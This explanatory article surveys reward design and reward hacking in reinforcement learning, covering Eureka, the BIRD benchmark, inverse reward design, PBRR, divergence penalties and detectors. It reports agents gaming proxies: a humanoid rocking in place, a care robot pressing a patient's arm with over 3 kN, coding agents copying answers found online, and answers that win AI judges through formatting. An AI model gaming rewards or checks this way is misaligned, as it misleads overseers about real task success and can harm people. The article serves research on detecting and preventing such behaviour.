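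Many participants had also discarded a better reward than the one they submitted. The researchers retrained agents on every reward each person had tried, using three standard algorithms. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had rejected a reward that clearly beat their final choice with at least one algorithm. A reward counted as clearly better if it averaged at least four more steps without hunger in a 200-step run, so the 68% may include some minor differences. Other differences were large, as when one participant tried a reward that gave 138,092 steps without hunger under DDQN and then submitted one that gave 1,031.

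### Scoring moments instead of totals

Most of the invalid rewards had a common cause. An agent maximises its total reward, but 83% of participants chose their numbers by asking how good each condition was by itself. One of them reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, and that being both hungry and thirsty was worst. That led to this reward:

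| Condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Only hungry | 0.3 |
| Only thirsty | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, which leaves the agent always hungry. Each number in the reward looks sensible on its own, though, because the agent has to drink before it can eat.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose food and water are nine steps apart, the longest distance in the smaller of the study's two grids. An agent at the food eats for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, earning 10. It then walks nine steps to the water while hungry and thirsty, losing 9. It drinks and walks back in ten steps, earning 0.3 per step, or 3 in total. The round trip earns 4 over 29 steps, or 0.14 per step, and less if thirst returns on the way back. Staying at the water earns up to 0.3 per step.

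If food and water are only three steps apart, the same calculation gives 8.2 over 17 steps, or 0.48 per step, and eating becomes the better policy. A designer who tested the reward in that layout would see an agent that eats and drinks as intended.

Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate, and knowing this didn't always help. One said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent collect reward at the water instead of looking for food. But that participant's own reward function gave 0.5 for that condition and failed when food and water were far apart.

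The study covers one small task whose objective can be stated in a sentence. Experts working for months on a familiar robot may do better than students given an hour with a new grid world. But a real task has many more conditions to score, and mistakes in how those scores add up are harder to spot.

### Revisions that keep the objective fixed

Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once as a setting of the learning algorithm, chosen to help the agent learn. Revising either definition is then legitimate.

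When a reward misstates the task by ranking outcomes wrongly, a designer can correct it. In the example above, the corrected reward is 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 when it is, so waiting at the water earns nothing. The old reward gave a higher score to a worse outcome, which would be a fault under any algorithm.

A designer can also tune the training reward freely, as long as they use the fixed statement of the task to judge which version is best. The reward can suit one algorithm, though it will probably need retuning when the algorithm changes. Testing it on layouts and random seeds not used in tuning shows how far it generalises.

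When an agent misbehaves, the loophole check from the previous section shows what to revise. If the statement of the task scores the bad behaviour above the intended behaviour, the designer should correct the statement. Otherwise, the designer should change the hints or the algorithm. The designer should not edit the statement because the task was hard to learn, since nobody could then tell whether the agent improved or the test got easier.

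### One round of automated revision

Language models can now run the whole loop. The best-known system, by Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, needs a description of the task, the source code of the simulator with any existing reward removed, and a *fitness function* that scores finished policies. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), an October 2026 benchmark study, documents one real round, in which a simulated robot arm had to press a button:

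1. **Propose.** The language model wrote eight reward functions as short programs, and all eight passed a check that the code ran properly.
2. **Train.** Each program trained its own policy for a million steps.
3. **Select.** The best policy pressed the button in 89% of tests and the worst in none. Eureka kept the program behind the best policy and dropped the other seven.
4. **Give feedback.** The language model received a record of how each part of the winning reward had changed during training, including the parts for reaching, pressing and centring. It used this to write a revised program for the next round.

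In the original experiments, Ma and colleagues ran five rounds of 16 candidates each, and repeated the whole search five times for each task. As rules of thumb, their feedback recommended rewriting the entire reward if success stayed near zero; rescaling, rewriting or dropping any part that barely changed during training; and shrinking any part that was much larger than the rest.

In one of Eureka's published examples, a reward for turning an object in a robot hand, the first draft gave more reward the further the fingertips were from the object. The revision reversed this and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. As printed, however, the penalty shrinks as the object spins faster, from about 0.2 just above the speed limit of 0.5 to about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5. A person reading the code could catch this, but Eureka evaluates a reward only by the policy it produces, so it can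 keep a term that doesn't do what its name suggests.

Across 29 simulated tasks, Eureka's rewards still beat those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks in 83% of cases. This is more impressive because the algorithm's settings had been tuned to suit the human rewards. But each search could try 80 candidates and keep the best, while the human rewards stayed fixed.

Eureka follows the advice to define the reward twice. The fitness function defines the task, and the generated program is the reward used in training. Keeping the two separate makes the search legitimate, but the result can only be as good as the fitness function. For a running humanoid, that function was the distance covered.

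### Which parts of the loop help

A single search for a reward function is unreliable. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) ran Eureka ten times on each of five simulated tasks, using a small, cheap language model. They did the same with their own system, LEARN-Opt, in which the language model generates its own measures of success. On every task, the final rewards from both systems did worse on average than the simulator's default reward. The best of the ten runs often did better, but the researchers picked it using success measures they had written themselves. Someone who uses LEARN-Opt because no such measure exists couldn't do that.

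Many later systems add refinements to Eureka's loop, such as larger populations of rewards or tree searches. Their inventors tested them on different tasks with different language models, so the published results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced BIRD, a benchmark that implements 14 methods in shared code so that they can be compared directly. The researchers tested six of them on 21 simulated robot tasks. Five of the six trained 40 policies per search, while the sixth, CARD, trained four. REvolve, which evolves several separate populations of rewards, did best in three of the four groups of tasks. Otherwise, no method consistently beat the rest.

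The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks, adding each one to Eureka and two other methods where it applied. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that earned the most under its own reward during training, instead of the last version
- summarising the feedback for the language model
- ranking rewards by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of its conversation

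BIRD did not find a clear benefit from feedback on each part of the reward, though Ma and colleagues found that removing it lowered Eureka's average score by 28.6% on one set of tasks. The two studies used different tasks, and BIRD used a much newer language model, which may benefit less from such feedback. With nine tasks and wide variation between them, BIRD could also have missed some modest benefits.

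Revision helped mainly on hard tasks. In one BIRD experiment, Eureka could try 16 rewards, either all at once or over several rounds with feedback. The choice made little difference on seven of ten tasks, but trying all 16 at once gave the worst results on three of the harder ones. This fits an earlier finding by Ma and colleagues that two rounds of 16 beat a single round of 32.

Revision also did not bring the generated rewards closer to the ones supplied with the benchmark tasks. The researchers measured this with EPIC, the distance between rewards described earlier, for four methods on ten robot-arm tasks. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations of method and task and rose in ten. It was also almost uncorrelated with the policies' performance. The search was finding rewards that train policies well, which is different from working out what the task's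 designer wanted.

### High scores and strange behaviour

BIRD's most important result for reward hacking comes from a small study in which two of its researchers watched 257 video clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each policy. They rated how fully each policy completed its task and, for most clips, how natural the behaviour looked. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

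| Tasks | Correlation between ratings and scores | Average human rating | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World: a robot arm handling objects | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| MuJoCo: simple simulated bodies | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Assistax: robots caring for a patient | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| HumanoidBench: walking and crawling | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

The poor agreement in the last two rows seems to have opposite causes. In the care tasks, the raters were too generous because they could see the robot reach the patient but often couldn't tell whether its tool was touching the right place. In the humanoid tasks, the benchmark gave high scores for upright forward movement that neither rater would call walking. The raters also gave nearly all the humanoid clips very low marks, and with so little variation the correlation would be low in any case.

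Of 67 humanoid policies, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's target reward, and all nine looked unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple policies by hand to see what other behavior would score well. One hopped along facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both scored about as well as the trained policies. Whether hopping counts as reward hacking depends on whether "walk" means more than moving forward at the right speed. Rocking in place is a clearer failure because the humanoid doesn't travel at all.

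In the most alarming case, a robot trained to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's own reward. But at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kg, which would cause severe pain in the real world.

There were only two raters, and both were authors who knew the purpose of the study. They agreed well about completion (a correlation of 0.83) but less well about naturalness (0.54). The force on the arm doesn't depend on their opinions, though, and few people would probably describe the rocking robot as walking.

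Replacing the benchmark score with an AI judge doesn't solve the problem yet. Some BIRD methods rank policies by showing video frames to a model that can interpret images. The judge was about as close to the benchmark as human raters for low-scoring policies, but its average error nearly doubled to about 0.42 for high-scoring ones, while the human error stayed near 0.23. The judge is therefore least reliable late in a search, when most candidates are good. It also scored some clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and the researchers noticed this only when they watched the clips.

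### Screening out misleading reward terms

The BIRD ratings concern faults in the benchmark's measure of success, but automated search can also produce rewards that fail by that measure. *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examined the rewards that Eureka and a rival, URDP, generated for 20 simulated robot-hand tasks.

| Outcome | Eureka | URDP |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking: high reward, failed task | 10.4% | 4.7% |
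| Training collapse: reward and success both stay near zero | 21.2% | 12.6% |

In one case, the hands had to open a pair of scissors, and the reward included a term for the scissors being open. The agent held them slightly open and kept collecting reward without completing the task.

These percentages describe generated rewards, many of which the search would later reject because their policies score badly on the fitness function. The share should be lower among the rewards it finally selects. The count also relies on the task's own success measure, so it would miss a policy that exploits that measure, as the rocking humanoid does.

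Yang and colleagues try to keep misleading terms out from the start. They took reward terms that Eureka and URDP had produced for 14 tasks, varied their weights, and trained 4,200 policies to see how success changed. They used the results to build a graph of which terms influence success. For a new task, a language model writes rewards in a single pass, using only terms that the graph connects to success.

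On six new tasks with the same kind of robot hands, agents trained on these rewards succeeded 85% of the time on average, about as often as agents trained with the methods that revise rewards over several rounds. When a language model guessed the graph instead of deriving it from data, the average success rate fell to 9%. On three tasks with a different type of robot, the method's success rates were 64%, 80% and 89%.

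The evidence from physical robots is more limited. The team recorded people steering a real robot through three tasks, with 25 successes and 25 failures for each, and checked whether the generated rewards scored the successes higher. The generated rewards did so in 96.5% of comparisons, against 53.9% for rewards written without the graph. But the team didn't train a policy on the real robot. The failures came from people attempting the task, not from an agent searching for loopholes, so the test provides little evidence about exploits. The paper also doesn't report a reward hacking rate for its own method to compare with the 10.4% and 4.7%.

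The method also does much of the computation for revision at the start. The 4,200 training runs took about 50 hours on eight graphics processors. A round of Eureka takes about an hour on the same hardware, so if Eureka needs four rounds per task, the graph makes up for its initial computing time after about 13 new tasks. The graph can only use terms it already contains, so a task involving liquids or soft materials would need new data.

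### What automation leaves to the designer

Automation spares the designer from writing reward code, adjusting weights and comparing the results, but it takes computing time. A BIRD search on a humanoid task took around 24 hours on one graphics processor, while an engineer might spend weeks on the same job. Most of these searches also need a reliable simulator, because they train dozens of policies and nearly all of them are bad.

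The designer still has to decide what counts as success, and a faster search makes mistakes in that decision more serious. A person revising a reward by hand usually watches the agent after each attempt and may notice a strange gait by the second or third. An automated search can test 40 policies without anyone watching, and it will select the one with the strange gait if that policy scores higher. The BIRD researchers expect the gap between scores and natural behaviour to widen as these methods improve, unless naturalness becomes part of the goal or the feedback. They haven't tested this prediction.

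People can supply some of what the score leaves out. Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic feedback with a person who watched the humanoid run and described what to correct. The resulting robot had a steadier gait but ran a little more slowly than the one trained for speed alone, so a search that selected on distance covered would have rejected it. A large majority of the 20 people who compared videos of the two preferred the steadier one.

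Designers can also check policies against a second measure that the search doesn't use. The care benchmark includes a separate reward meant to reflect patients' preferences, and the robot that pressed too hard scored poorly on it. A designer who checked both scores would have had a warning before watching any video. But if the designer then adds the second measure to the search, it will no longer be an independent check, because later policies will be selected to score well on it too.

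## Training on a reward known to be imperfect

Revising a reward fixes only the faults someone notices, so an agent will often train on a reward that is still wrong somewhere. Some training methods assume the reward is flawed, and either treat it as evidence about the true objective or limit how far the agent can move away from acceptable behaviour to raise its score.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

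*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that has to drive to a target. She expects it to encounter only dirt and grass, so she rewards reaching the target quickly and penalises crossing grass. The robot then encounters lava, which her reward doesn't cover, so it may drive straight in if it optimises the reward as written.

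Their solution rests on one assumption. A designer is more likely to write a particular reward if it leads to good behaviour, judged by the true objective, in the environment she has in mind. In symbols,

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return in the training environment)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β (beta) is how skilled the robot assumes the designer to be. Bayes' rule then reverses the formula, giving the probability of each possible true reward in light of the one she wrote.

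Suppose Alice's reward gives 10 for the target, −1 for each dirt square and −3 for each grass square. In her training environment, the robot can reach the target over seven dirt squares, or over three dirt squares and two grass ones. Her reward sends it over the dirt. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the only other reward she might have written treats grass like dirt and sends the robot over the grass. With β at 1, the probabilities are:

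| Possible true reward | True return over dirt | True return over grass | Chance that Alice penalises grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass costs 3 | 3 | 1 | 88% |
| Grass costs 1, like dirt | 3 | 5 | 12% |

If the two true rewards were equally likely at first, the robot can now be 88% sure that Alice wants it to avoid grass. But it has learned nothing about lava. The training environment had none, so two true rewards that differ only in the value of lava would give the same returns in training.

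In a new environment, the robot can take a short path over three dirt squares and one lava square, or a detour over seven dirt squares. Suppose lava is equally likely to be worth 10, 0 or −10.

| Route | Lava worth 10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth −10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | 17 | 7 | −3 | 7 | −3 |
| Around it | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A robot that maximises its average reward across the possible reward functions crosses the lava, because the average doesn't reflect how uncertain the robot is about the lava's reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the highest worst-case reward, so it goes around.

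The tests used grid worlds with no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 noisy measurements of each square. The cautious robot still entered lava less often than one that optimized the reward as written. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

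Another version tested reward hacking. Two sensors always agreed in training, but one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. Alice could have based her reward on either sensor and seen the same behaviour in training, so the robot had no basis for favouring one. It went to a target that both sensors identified.

Inverse reward design infers the intended reward from the one the designer wrote, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations. One of the paper's shortcuts turns the first problem into the second. It works out how the robot would behave under Alice's reward in training, then treats that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times.

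The designer has to supply the training environment, a set of possible true rewards and a value for β. The program needs a lot of computation because it has to solve a planning problem for each reward it considers. Another drawback is that the robot avoids a pot of gold as well as lava, since both are unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer about unfamiliar things will work better than always avoiding them.

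The method fails if the set of possible rewards contains nothing close to the true one, and it doesn't model mistakes that designers make consistently. It also can't correct a reward that already produces bad behaviour in training. Given the score from the boat race, it would infer that circling the lagoon was close to what the designer wanted.

### A separate reward for each environment

The same kind of inference can make rewards easier to write. A household robot's reward has to work in every room, and changing a weight to fix its behaviour in one room may spoil it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) presents a method that lets designers write a separate reward for each training environment, then looks for true rewards that would explain all of them. If Alice had a second training environment with lava in it, the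 reward she wrote for it would supply the missing evidence.

They compared this with the usual method of writing one reward for all environments. Thirty people recruited online used both methods to set the weights for a robot in five grid worlds, and another 60 did so for a robot arm working near a person and a vase. Writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average. In new environments, it also reduced *regret*, the true return lost by not taking the best path, by 69.8%. The inference accounted for only part of this improvement. When the researchers applied it to the single rewards too, regret fell but was still significantly higher than with separate rewards.

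Follow-up studies found smaller average reductions of 25.7% in time and 43.6% in regret. Separate rewards helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. With two types, the trade-offs were easy under either method, and with all five, each separate reward was as hard to write as a single shared reward. The time saving was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

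The main limitation is that participants could see the path the robot was supposed to take, and only had to find weights that reproduced it. Real designers also have to decide what good behaviour looks like. The study didn't test caution in unfamiliar situations either, because the robots planned with the average of the inferred rewards.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

A designer who can't write a reward that works even in training can ask people to compare pairs of runs. The standard way to turn their answers into a reward model is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that people prefer the run with the higher return more often as the difference grows:

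P(first run preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G₁ − G₂))

Here G₁ and G₂ are the returns that the reward model gives the two runs. If G₁ is 3 and G₂ is 2, the formula predicts that a person will choose the first run 73% of the time. If the person chooses the second, training adjusts the reward model to raise the predicted probability of that choice. Repeating this over many comparisons gives a reward that fits most of the choices.

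Like any proxy, the fitted reward can be exploited, especially where it scores behaviour unlike anything people compared.

Laidlaw and colleagues measured this effect in a language model. They trained it on a small reward model and used a larger, more robust one to stand in for the true reward. The language model's score on the larger reward model fell from 16.37 before this training to 9.16 after it. For their other tasks, they also trained an agent directly on the true reward to see how well it could do. They did not do this for the language model because, with enough training, it exploited the larger reward model too.

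### Repairing a written reward

Learning a reward entirely from comparisons takes many answers, while a written reward may be wrong in only a few situations. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, combine the two approaches. Their method, *Preference-Based Reward Repair* (PBRR), keeps the written reward and learns a correction to add to it:

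repaired reward = written reward + correction

The correction starts at zero. In each round, the program trains a policy on the current reward, and people compare the policy's runs with those of a reference policy, such as an existing controller. A neural network then fits the correction to all the comparisons so far.

One comparison can support several corrections. Suppose the written reward gives 30 to a boat that circles and 20 to one that finishes slowly, and a person prefers the slow finish. The program could raise the second score or lower the first. Raising it would also reward whatever the slow boat did badly. PBRR therefore adds two penalties:

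- If the written reward already ranks a pair correctly, the first penalty keeps the correction small for both runs.
- If it ranks the pair wrongly, the second keeps the correction small for the preferred run, so most of the change falls on the rejected one.

Both penalties fade over the rounds because the written reward may also be wrong in other ways, such as scoring good behaviour too low.

The researchers tested PBRR on the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations from Pan and colleagues, and on a grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. The robot can cheat by standing in a sprinkler, which makes every plant look watered. In the insulin task, the true reward was the patient's health and the proxy was the cost of treatment, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' choice.

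The researchers tested PBRR against five other methods. Two learned a reward from comparisons alone, and two learned a correction without PBRR's penalties. In each pair, one method also stayed close to the reference policy. The fifth method used no comparisons and trained on the written reward while staying close to the reference policy. They ran each method three times and scaled the results so that the reference policy scored 0 and an agent trained on the true reward scored 1.

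After two corrections, PBRR was well ahead of every other method in three of the four tasks. In the traffic task, it tied with one of the methods that learned from comparisons alone. By the end, it matched or beat every other method in all four tasks. The other methods were less stable, and some got worse as they received more comparisons, so a designer who couldn't measure the true reward wouldn't know when to stop. PBRR became less stable and scored lower in every task when the researchers removed its two penalties.

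PBRR requires a written reward, a reference policy and someone to answer the questions. The reference policy doesn't have to be good, since PBRR matched or beat competing methods even with a randomly initialised one. But a program generated all the answers from the true reward and added random errors, so the experiments didn't test whether PBRR can cope with mistakes that people make consistently.

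Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it does at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free answers, comparisons between all the runs of the two policies, and a repaired reward that fits every answer. The answers in the experiments were not error-free. A repaired reward can still contain errors that an agent can exploit. In the insulin task, training on the repaired reward for longer eventually made the results worse.

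### Staying close to a reference policy

Another option is to leave the proxy unchanged and limit how far training can move the agent from a reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues base such a method on their definition of reward hacking. Under this definition, an agent hacks a proxy if it ends up with less true reward than the reference policy. The definition also requires the proxy and the true reward to be positively correlated under the reference policy, and ρ (rho) denotes that correlation.

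The correlation gives no information about situations the reference policy never reaches, and little about those it rarely reaches. The hacking agents usually ended up in such situations, as when cars stopped permanently on the slip road.

The method therefore penalises the agent for spending its time differently from the reference policy. For each combination of state and action, let p be the share of time that the reference policy spends there and q the new policy's share, with later steps given less weight. The *chi-squared divergence* is

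χ² = (sum of q² / p) − 1

The χ² divergence is zero when the two policies spend their time in the same way. Suppose the reference policy spends 1% of its time stopped on the slip road and 99% driving. The table compares the method's penalty, the square root of χ², with the *KL divergence*, the usual measure in training chatbots.

| Time the new policy spends stopped | √χ² | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
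| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| 50% | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 9.9 | 4.6 |

If the reference policy stopped only 0.01% of the time, √χ² for a car that always stops would rise to about 100, but the KL divergence would rise only to 9.2. The chi-squared penalty therefore discourages very unusual behaviour more strongly than the KL penalty does.

Chatbot training also usually compares the actions that two policies choose in each situation, without considering where those actions lead. Small differences can add up. In the insulin simulation, one policy gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy, but the patient's blood sugar went far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing where they lead. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two comparisons to diverge for language-model agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

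### What the penalty guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the new policy's true reward. If gains over the reference policy are measured in standard deviations of each reward under that policy, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) × √χ²) / ρ

Suppose the proxy gain is 2 and √χ² is 3. If ρ is 0.8, the true gain is at least (2 − 0.6 × 3) / 0.8 = 0.25, so the new policy is certain to beat the reference policy. If ρ is only 0.4, the lower bound is −1.9, and the new policy could be much worse than the reference policy.

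The table shows the true reward that agents earned in five tasks. Higher is better, and scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with KL penalty on actions | Proxy with χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
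| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone led to hacking in all five tasks, while agents trained with the χ² penalty beat the reference policy in every task. In the tomato task, the penalised agent also beat the one trained on the true reward, presumably because training on the true reward had not found the best policy.

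The drawback of staying close to the reference policy is clearest in the pandemic simulation, where the χ² penalty closed only 11% of the gap between that policy and the agent trained on the true reward, compared with 84% in traffic and 86% in the insulin task. A KL penalty on states did better there, but still closed only 21%.

The designer has to supply a reference policy and choose the strength of the penalty, but doesn't have to list forbidden behaviours, as a constraint would require. The right strength depends on ρ, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of strengths and reported the one that gave the highest true reward for each kind of penalty. The table therefore shows what a well-tuned penalty can achieve, and a designer without the true reward may do worse. However, the χ² penalty on states and actions worked over a wider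 range of strengths than penalties on actions alone.

The guarantee also means little if the reference policy is poor. A car that drives better than a reckless driver may still be dangerous. If the reference policy never enters some useful situation, the guarantee doesn't cover any policy that does. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that PBRR did better than an approach that trains on the written reward and keeps the learned policy close to the reference policy, in part because their reference policies weren't good enough for that approach.

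### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every possible true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. They train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. In the same units as before, the worst possible true gain is

ρ × proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

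For the earlier example, this gives limits of 0.26 when ρ is 0.8 and −1.2 when ρ is 0.4, slightly better than the previous 0.25 and −1.9.

Liu and colleagues tested the new method on the same five tasks. It had higher worst-case returns than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues and was competitive on true reward. The higher worst-case returns are unsurprising, since the new method maximises worst-case return.

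Part of the improvement came from estimating χ² more accurately. Both methods estimate it by training a neural network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. The original method trained this network too little, and agents still visited situations that the reference policy never reached. Training the network for longer also improved the original method's worst-case returns.

Liu and colleagues calculated returns without the runs in which an agent visited such situations, and reported separately how often these visits happened. Hacking is most likely in the excluded runs, so the returns may look better than they should.

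In a broader and more convincing test, the researchers sampled 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations for the traffic and pandemic tasks. The new method had the highest average return and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known measurements. It finds the weights under which the policy would do worst, and a designer can use them to see which part of the reward to fix. This version's advantage shrank when the true reward included a measurement that was not among the known ones.

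The correlation is still unknown in practice. Liu and colleagues tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen correlation ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. This method doesn't require the true reward, but the worst-case return is only meaningful if the assumed correlation is right. In the example, a designer who assumes ρ is 0.8 would expect a gain of at least 0.26, but the agent could lose 1.2 if ρ is really 0.4.

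### Trusting the reward less when estimates disagree

Disagreement between several estimates of a reward might reveal where it is unreliable. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses this idea to adjust how an agent values its actions. The agent keeps five estimates of each action's value, and three simulated annotators score the reward. With the paper's settings, the adjusted value is

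average estimated value / (1 + disagreement among estimates + disagreement among annotators)

An action's value falls from 10 to 5 if the two disagreements add up to 1. The formula works backwards for negative values, though, because the same disagreement raises a value of −10 to −5.

Singha tested the method in grid worlds where the agent should reach a goal worth 10 but can repeatedly collect 4 at a trap. In the largest grid, the method reduced visits to traps by 93.6% compared with a standard algorithm.

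The evidence doesn't support relying on this figure. One simulated annotator made errors five times as large at traps as elsewhere, so the experiment's design made the annotators disagree more at traps. In the smallest grid, the method still reduced trap visits from 16.2 to 4 per run without the annotators, so disagreement among the agent's own estimates may help. But the results for that grid are inconsistent, because Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between the agent's observed and true returns, while the returns themselves, 9.1 and −4.0, are 13.1 apart. An agent that used all 40 steps without reaching the goal, with a penalty of 0.1 per step, would also have a true return of −4.0.

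Liu and colleagues tested a related idea on the chatbot task by using several reward models together, but true reward improved only slightly over the reference policy. Disagreement between reward estimates can reveal only errors that the estimates don't share, so it might not have exposed the robot hand that merely appeared to grasp an object.

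## Detecting reward hacking during training and use

The methods in the previous section limit the damage from a faulty reward, but none finds every fault, so someone still has to watch what the agent does during training and after release. Tracking the reward alone won't reveal exploits, because they raise it just as real improvements do.

### Comparing reward with outcome

A team can monitor training in five steps:

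1. Before training, choose at least one measure of the true outcome, and never train on it.
2. At regular checkpoints (saved copies of the policy), record the average reward and the outcome.
3. Read or watch the runs that earned the most reward.
4. Test the policy under changed conditions to see whether its high scores survive.
5. If the reward keeps rising while the outcome stalls or falls, stop, return to an earlier checkpoint and find the cause.

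The next table gives invented figures for a coding agent. The agent's reward is the share of visible tests its programs pass, and the outcome measure is the share of hidden tests they pass.

| Checkpoint | Visible tests passed (reward) | Hidden tests passed (outcome) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 29% | 2 |
| 2 | 48% | 45% | 3 |
| 3 | 62% | 57% | 5 |
| 4 | 74% | 60% | 14 |
| 5 | 86% | 52% | 34 |
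| 6 | 95% | 38% | 57 |

The gap nearly triples at checkpoint 4 while the outcome is still improving, so the team should start reading the agent's programs closely then. At checkpoint 5 the outcome falls, and the team should stop training. It can go back to checkpoint 4, or to checkpoint 3 if the programs show that the agent was already cheating at checkpoint 4. Resuming with the same reward and tests would probably lead to the same exploit, so the team has to close the loophole first.

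Small samples can hide this pattern or make it appear when it isn't there. If each outcome figure came from 50 programs that passed or failed, a drop from 60% to 52% could easily be chance, but with 400 programs it probably would not be. The outcome measure also loses some of its independence whenever the team uses it to pick a checkpoint. Picking the best of six checkpoints does little harm, but a team that picks the best of several hundred needs another measure for its final evaluation.

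### Reading the successful runs

An outcome measure can't detect a shortcut that produces the right answer. Staff at the AI evaluation centre of NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed transcripts of agents attempting 40 security puzzles from the Cybench benchmark. They found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a puzzle by finding the answer or a walkthrough online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. A similar shortcut exists in SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix old bugs in public software, because later versions of the software already contain the fixes. A copied fix would pass hidden tests too, so only the transcript shows how the agent got it.

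*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to catch agents that cheat on programming problems: hidden tests, a language model judge, and a check for edits to the test files. It verified the results against human review. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Hidden tests also can't distinguish a cheat from an honest program with a bug. The BIRD study found that judges that work from video are less dependable.

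People and model judges can both misread a transcript. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on either by planting exploits in coding tasks so that software can record whether an agent uses one. This reliably detects the use of planted exploits, though an agent may also find others.

### Detectors and stress tests

Reading transcripts takes time, so researchers have built programs that flag suspicious runs. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) combined six detectors and tested them in 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. One detector flags a run if its reward is out of proportion to its true outcome. Another flags a falling correlation between the two, and others flag odd sequences of actions or impossibly high scores.

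Three experts labelled 2,156 runs and judged that 21.3% involved hacking. The detectors found 81.7% of the hacks (their *recall*), and 78.4% of the runs they flagged were hacks (their *precision*). Two of the detectors need a measure of the true objective. Detectors that look only for anomalies do not, but the performance of those that Pan and colleagues tested varied greatly from task to task.

In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) revised this work and added a test under changed conditions. A real improvement should survive changes that don't matter to the task, so if a simulated robot loses its high reward when researchers alter the physics slightly, it was probably exploiting the simulator.

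For language models, the *Evaluator Stress Test* changes an answer in two ways and has an AI judge score the new versions. Some versions change the format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points, and keep the meaning. Others reword the content and keep the format. Let F be the average drop in score after format changes and C the average drop after content changes. The test flags an answer if

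F / (F + C)

is above a threshold, which means that the score depended mainly on formatting.

In one of the paper's examples, the judge scored two answers 8.2 and 8.1 out of 10, but people scored them 5.1 and 7.9. The answer people preferred had an F of 0.08 and a C of 0.15, giving a ratio of 0.35. The other had an F of 0.31 and a C of −0.12, because rewording raised its score. Its ratio was 1.6, although the paper says the ratio always lies between 0 and 1. This answer is still easy to flag, but if its F had been 0.10, the ratio would have been −5 and the test would have missed it, even though it still gained from its formatting.

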